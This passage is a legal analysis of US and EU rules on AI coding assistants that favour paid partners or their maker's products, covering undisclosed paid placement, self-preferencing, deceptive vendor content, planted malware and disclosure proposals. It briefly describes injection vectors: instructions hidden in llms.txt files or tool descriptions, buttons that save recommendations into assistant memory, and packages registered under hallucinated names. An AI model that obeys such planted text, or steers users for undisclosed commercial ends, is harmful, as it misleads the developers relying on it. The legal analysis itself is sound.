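In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't need to show that anyone was actually deceived (Free Press, 2026). It also doesn't have to weigh the harm against any benefits, as it does for unfairness, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. Section 5 can also protect businesses. In FTC v. IFC Credit (2008), a federal court in Illinois rejected the argument that only individuals count as consumers.

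The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies Section 5 to recommendations. They aren't binding law, but in one example similar to a steered assistant, a website ranks headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher places. The FTC considers these rankings deceptive even if the site never claims to be independent. Disclosing the payments doesn't make the rankings acceptable, because the payments determine the order. The site can earn commissions that don't affect the ranking, but it must disclose them clearly.

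The FTC has applied the same principle to a real website. In 2020, the loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it sold places in rankings it had described as objective.

Whether an assistant can be an "endorser" is less certain, because the Guides define the term as an actual or apparent individual, group or institution. Mondaq's *FTC Disclosures Still a Focus in Interactive Media* reports that the 2023 revision extended the term to virtual influencers, which supports including assistants. The FTC could also treat the company behind the assistant as the endorser, or rely on Section 5 alone.

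*The Luring Test*, a 2023 post by Atleson of the FTC's staff, warned businesses about using generative AI to influence consumers. Slashdot's *America's FTC Warns Businesses Not to Use AI to Harm Consumers* quotes his concern about answers steering people to a product because of a commercial relationship. Later guidance, described in Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots*, told companies to mark paid content in chatbot answers. But staff posts don't bind the agency, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency deleted more than 300 older posts in March 2025.

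In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on companies that distort their AI systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims. Its examples concern ideology, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives". The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* (2026) quotes a sentence about steering outputs "toward unexpected objectives", which could include a partner's sales. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even if finalized, it would only describe how the agency interprets Section 5.

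EU consumer law has more specific rules on paid placement. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) bans undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results, and paid promotion disguised as editorial content. In Peek & Cloppenburg (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that payment for editorial promotion needn't be money if it has a value and is clearly linked to the promotion. Free cloud credits could therefore count as payment.

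However, the directive protects only people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. It covers a student building a hobby app, but not a freelancer building the same app for a client.

Business buyers have to rely on other rules, such as the E-Commerce Directive (2000/31/EC), which requires online commercial communications to be identifiable as such and to show on whose behalf they are made, whether or not the reader is a consumer. Countries can go further, as Germany does in its Act against Unfair Competition, which bans hiding the commercial purpose of a practice from consumers or other market participants if hiding it is likely to change their decision.

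The Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive (2006/114/EC) specifically protects traders. It covers any representation made to promote goods or services that is likely to deceive its audience and either affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. Courts can order an advertiser to stop without proof of actual loss, intent or negligence. But the directive does not expressly require advertisers to label paid recommendations, so a business would have to argue that failing to disclose the payment was misleading.

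The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans some manipulation whether the victim is a consumer or a professional. This ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Four conditions have to be met:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
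- The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A hidden payment might satisfy the first three, but overpaying somewhat for a database is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Act's recitals mention financial interests, so a choice that ruined a small company would be a stronger case. They also say that lawful, ordinary advertising isn't manipulation in itself.

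### A maker that favours its own services

Under the FTC's Guides, a ranking method is misleading if it places products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site's operator, even if nobody paid for the placement. This could apply to an assistant that presents itself as neutral but favours its maker's products. If Gemini favoured Google Cloud, for example, Google could answer that people expect its assistant to do so. The Guides require disclosure when a significant minority of the audience doesn't understand or expect the connection, so a survey of users could settle much of that dispute.

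US competition law has no general ban on self-preferencing. A violation of Section 2 of the Sherman Act requires monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, as well as conduct that excludes rivals. In 2013, the FTC closed an investigation into whether Google favoured its own content in search, after concluding that the changes it examined could plausibly be justified as improvements for users.

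Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (Regulation 2022/1925) forbids a "gatekeeper" to rank its own products or services above similar ones from other companies. The European Commission generally designates a company as a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. By the end of 2025 it had designated seven companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The designations covered services such as Google Search, Amazon's marketplace and Windows, but no coding assistant.

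The EU's Digital Markets Act could in principle apply to a coding assistant. Its definition of ranking includes cases where the user sees only one result, which fits an assistant that names a single database. The European Commission can also designate virtual assistants, which the Act defines as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. Whether that definition covers a coding agent is untested.

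In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Designating a cloud service alone might not stop its owner's assistant from favouring it, because the definition of ranking doesn't mention cloud services. A recommendation for Google Cloud inside Google Search would be much closer to what the existing ban covers.

Ordinary EU competition law applies to any dominant company, whether or not it is a gatekeeper. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. But it also held that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by favouring its own products, and that the circumstances matter. A competitor would first have to show that the assistant's maker is dominant in some market, which is hard while developers can switch between several strong assistants.

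### Deceptive vendor content

A vendor that openly praises its own product is advertising and needs evidence for its factual claims. If automated generative engine optimization (GEO) adds an invented statistic to a product page, the vendor can be liable because Section 5 of the US FTC Act doesn't require an intent to deceive. A competitor can also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act.

Under the Guides, a review site is deceptive if it appears independent but a manufacturer secretly runs it. Advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may also be liable for endorsements they know or should know are deceptive, which matters to firms that sell GEO. A separate FTC rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, allows civil penalties for buying fake signs of social media influence. GitHub stars might count, but the FTC wrote the rule with followers and likes in mind.

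Text that only an assistant reads is a harder case, because the vendor has said nothing directly to a person. EU law has a precedent in Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology (2013), where a company had put a rival's names into its website's metatags, which search engines read but visitors normally don't see. The Court of Justice held that this was advertising because the company used the metatags to bring people to its site, even though those people couldn't see the text. The same reasoning could cover instructions in an llms.txt file or a tool description. But the court didn't rule that the metatags were misleading, and a claimant would still have to show that the instructions were.

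The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found would be easier to challenge, because the label visitors see doesn't mention the attempt to save a recommendation.

### Planted malware

Criminal law is clearest about packages that steal passwords or damage files. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers obtaining information from a computer without authorization and intentionally causing damage by knowingly transmitting code. In the EU, Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalize intentional, unauthorized access and interference, at least in cases that aren't minor.

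An attacker might argue that the victim's own assistant chose to install the package. This argument looks weak, because agreeing to install an email tool isn't agreeing to have passwords stolen, and victims have long installed malware voluntarily. Catching the attacker is usually a bigger problem than answering this defense.

Registering a package name that models invent is not hacking in itself. The legality depends on what the package does and what its publisher claims. A vendor that used such a name to route email through its own servers might not be committing a computer crime, but it could be deceiving users if it hid who was handling their messages.

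### A partner's paid database

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to store customer orders. The assistant installs a database that costs $70 a month, though a suitable rival costs $20 a month. The database company pays the assistant's maker $100 for each new customer, but neither the maker nor the assistant tells the developer.

| Rule | Facts that would decide the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
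| US: FTC Act, Section 5 | Whether payment affected the choice, whether users would expect it, and whether it would matter to them | Strongest case for liability |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Whether the developer was acting outside work | No protection for a business purchase |
| EU: E-Commerce Directive and national law | Whether the choice was a paid promotion that users couldn't recognize | A serious argument, varying by country |
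| EU: Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive | Whether the assistant's words or silence misled the business and affected its purchase | Possible, but untested |
| EU: Digital Markets Act | Whether the assistant is part of a gatekeeper's designated service | Probably doesn't apply |
| EU: AI Act | Whether a deceptive technique caused significant harm | Unlikely for a $50 monthly difference |

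Under US law, the contract and system prompt would matter most. If the maker told the model to prefer the partner because of the fee, the case resembles the paid headphone rankings, and a vague notice that "some vendors pay us" wouldn't be enough. If the maker chose the database through honest tests and would have earned the fee anyway, a clear disclosure would probably be enough.

The FTC would also have to prove what users were led to believe. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to promise anything specific. He cites Kraft v. FTC (1992), under which the agency can infer an implied claim from an advertisement only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise, the agency needs evidence such as consumer surveys. The case would be simpler if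 the assistant had told the developer that it chose the database purely on price and quality, because that is a specific claim that the contract could show to be false.

A $50 price difference would help show that the payment mattered, though the developer might care about the maker's divided interests even if the prices were equal. A notice in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because the Guides require online disclosures to be unavoidable. The maker would do better to show one before the agent installs anything. The database company could also be liable, as a manufacturer that buys a higher ranking can be.

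In the EU, the first question is whether the developer is acting as a consumer or a business. For a business purchase, lawyers would next ask whether installing a package counts as a commercial communication or a representation at all. An agent plainly makes one when it explains why it recommends a database, but if it adds a line of code without comment, its maker could argue that it only carried out a task.

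If the fee went to a gatekeeper's designated service, the Digital Markets Act could matter even though the database belongs to someone else, because Article 6(5) requires ranking conditions to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory.

### Bias that nobody intended

An assistant may choose the same $70 database because its training data contained many examples that used it. Sayyed emphasizes that motive is irrelevant to deception, so good intentions wouldn't protect the maker. But deception still requires a misleading claim or omission, so the FTC may have no grounds to act if the maker never promised neutral choices and has no commercial tie to disclose. The FTC's proposal also treats errors caused by technical limits differently from deliberate steering.

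It is hard to say what an unbiased assistant would have picked. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that a model has no neutral state before its developers make choices, and that many requests have no single best answer. ACT, a trade group for app developers, similarly objects that the best output depends on the product and its use. These objections are stronger against a general accuracy standard than against a rule about payments, because a regulator can establish that a company received $100 per customer without knowing which database was best.

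Unintended bias can become a legal problem once the maker knows about it. If an audit showed a strong preference for one vendor and the maker kept advertising "unbiased recommendations", the maker would lack evidence for that claim.

The main exception is the Digital Markets Act. Article 6(5) doesn't mention intent, so a gatekeeper whose designated service ranked its own products higher by accident might still break it. According to the AI Act's recitals, its prohibition doesn't require a company to intend significant harm, but it applies only if the system uses a prohibited technique, and a skewed default probably isn't one.

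### Whether makers should have to disclose more

A proposed US law, the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (Magaziner, 2026), would make paid influence on AI answers much easier to challenge. The draft, dated August 11, covers recommendations made under a commercial arrangement, including general advice that omits brands because of one. It also covers answers that use a system prompt, retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement. Companies would have to keep a register of these deals and let users ask whether one affected an answer. An injured person could sue for their loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award for knowing violations.

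The draft has gaps in its coverage of coding assistants. It applies to consumer-facing tools with more than 50,000 monthly users, so a tool sold only to companies might not be covered. It also applies only when there is an exchange of money or something else of value, which may not exist when a maker promotes its own cloud. The disclosure must stay with a saved or shared conversation, but a colleague who inherits only the code wouldn't see it.

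The best argument for a duty to disclose is that users can't discover a private contract by examining the assistant's work, but the maker knows about it. Disclosure also leaves the maker free to recommend its partner. The drawbacks are extra notices and the risk that people stop reading them. Under the draft, one paid dataset used in fine-tuning might require a notice on a huge number of answers, most of them unrelated to the company that supplied it.

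US law also limits what the government can make companies say. In Zauderer (1985), the Supreme Court allowed compulsory disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, and in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) it declined to extend that rule to contested matters. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *The Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) opposes making companies describe their own ideological aims, but suggests that a duty to publish system prompts might survive a court challenge. The text already exists, so the company wouldn't have to write a statement it disagrees with. The comment cites a study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. A vendor's payment is also a plain fact, so a narrow duty to disclose it should be easier to defend than a duty to admit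 bias.

A published system prompt would reveal an instruction to favour a partner, but not a preference learned in training. Compulsory audits could cover both, and without them makers can choose to publish only flattering results. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF consider it premature to require benchmark results, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are meant to. In VIBench, for example, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to favour Google depended on which models it was compared with. A law that required a single bias score could mislead buyers and give makers a number to optimize.

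The three groups think benchmarks are better used for now to check claims that companies already choose to make. A maker that advertises neutral recommendations could then have to produce the tests behind the claim. Sayyed suggests that before the FTC finalizes its policy, it use its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer questions. He wants evidence of what companies promise, what users expect and whether steering happens. The FTC could also use these orders to request partnership contracts.
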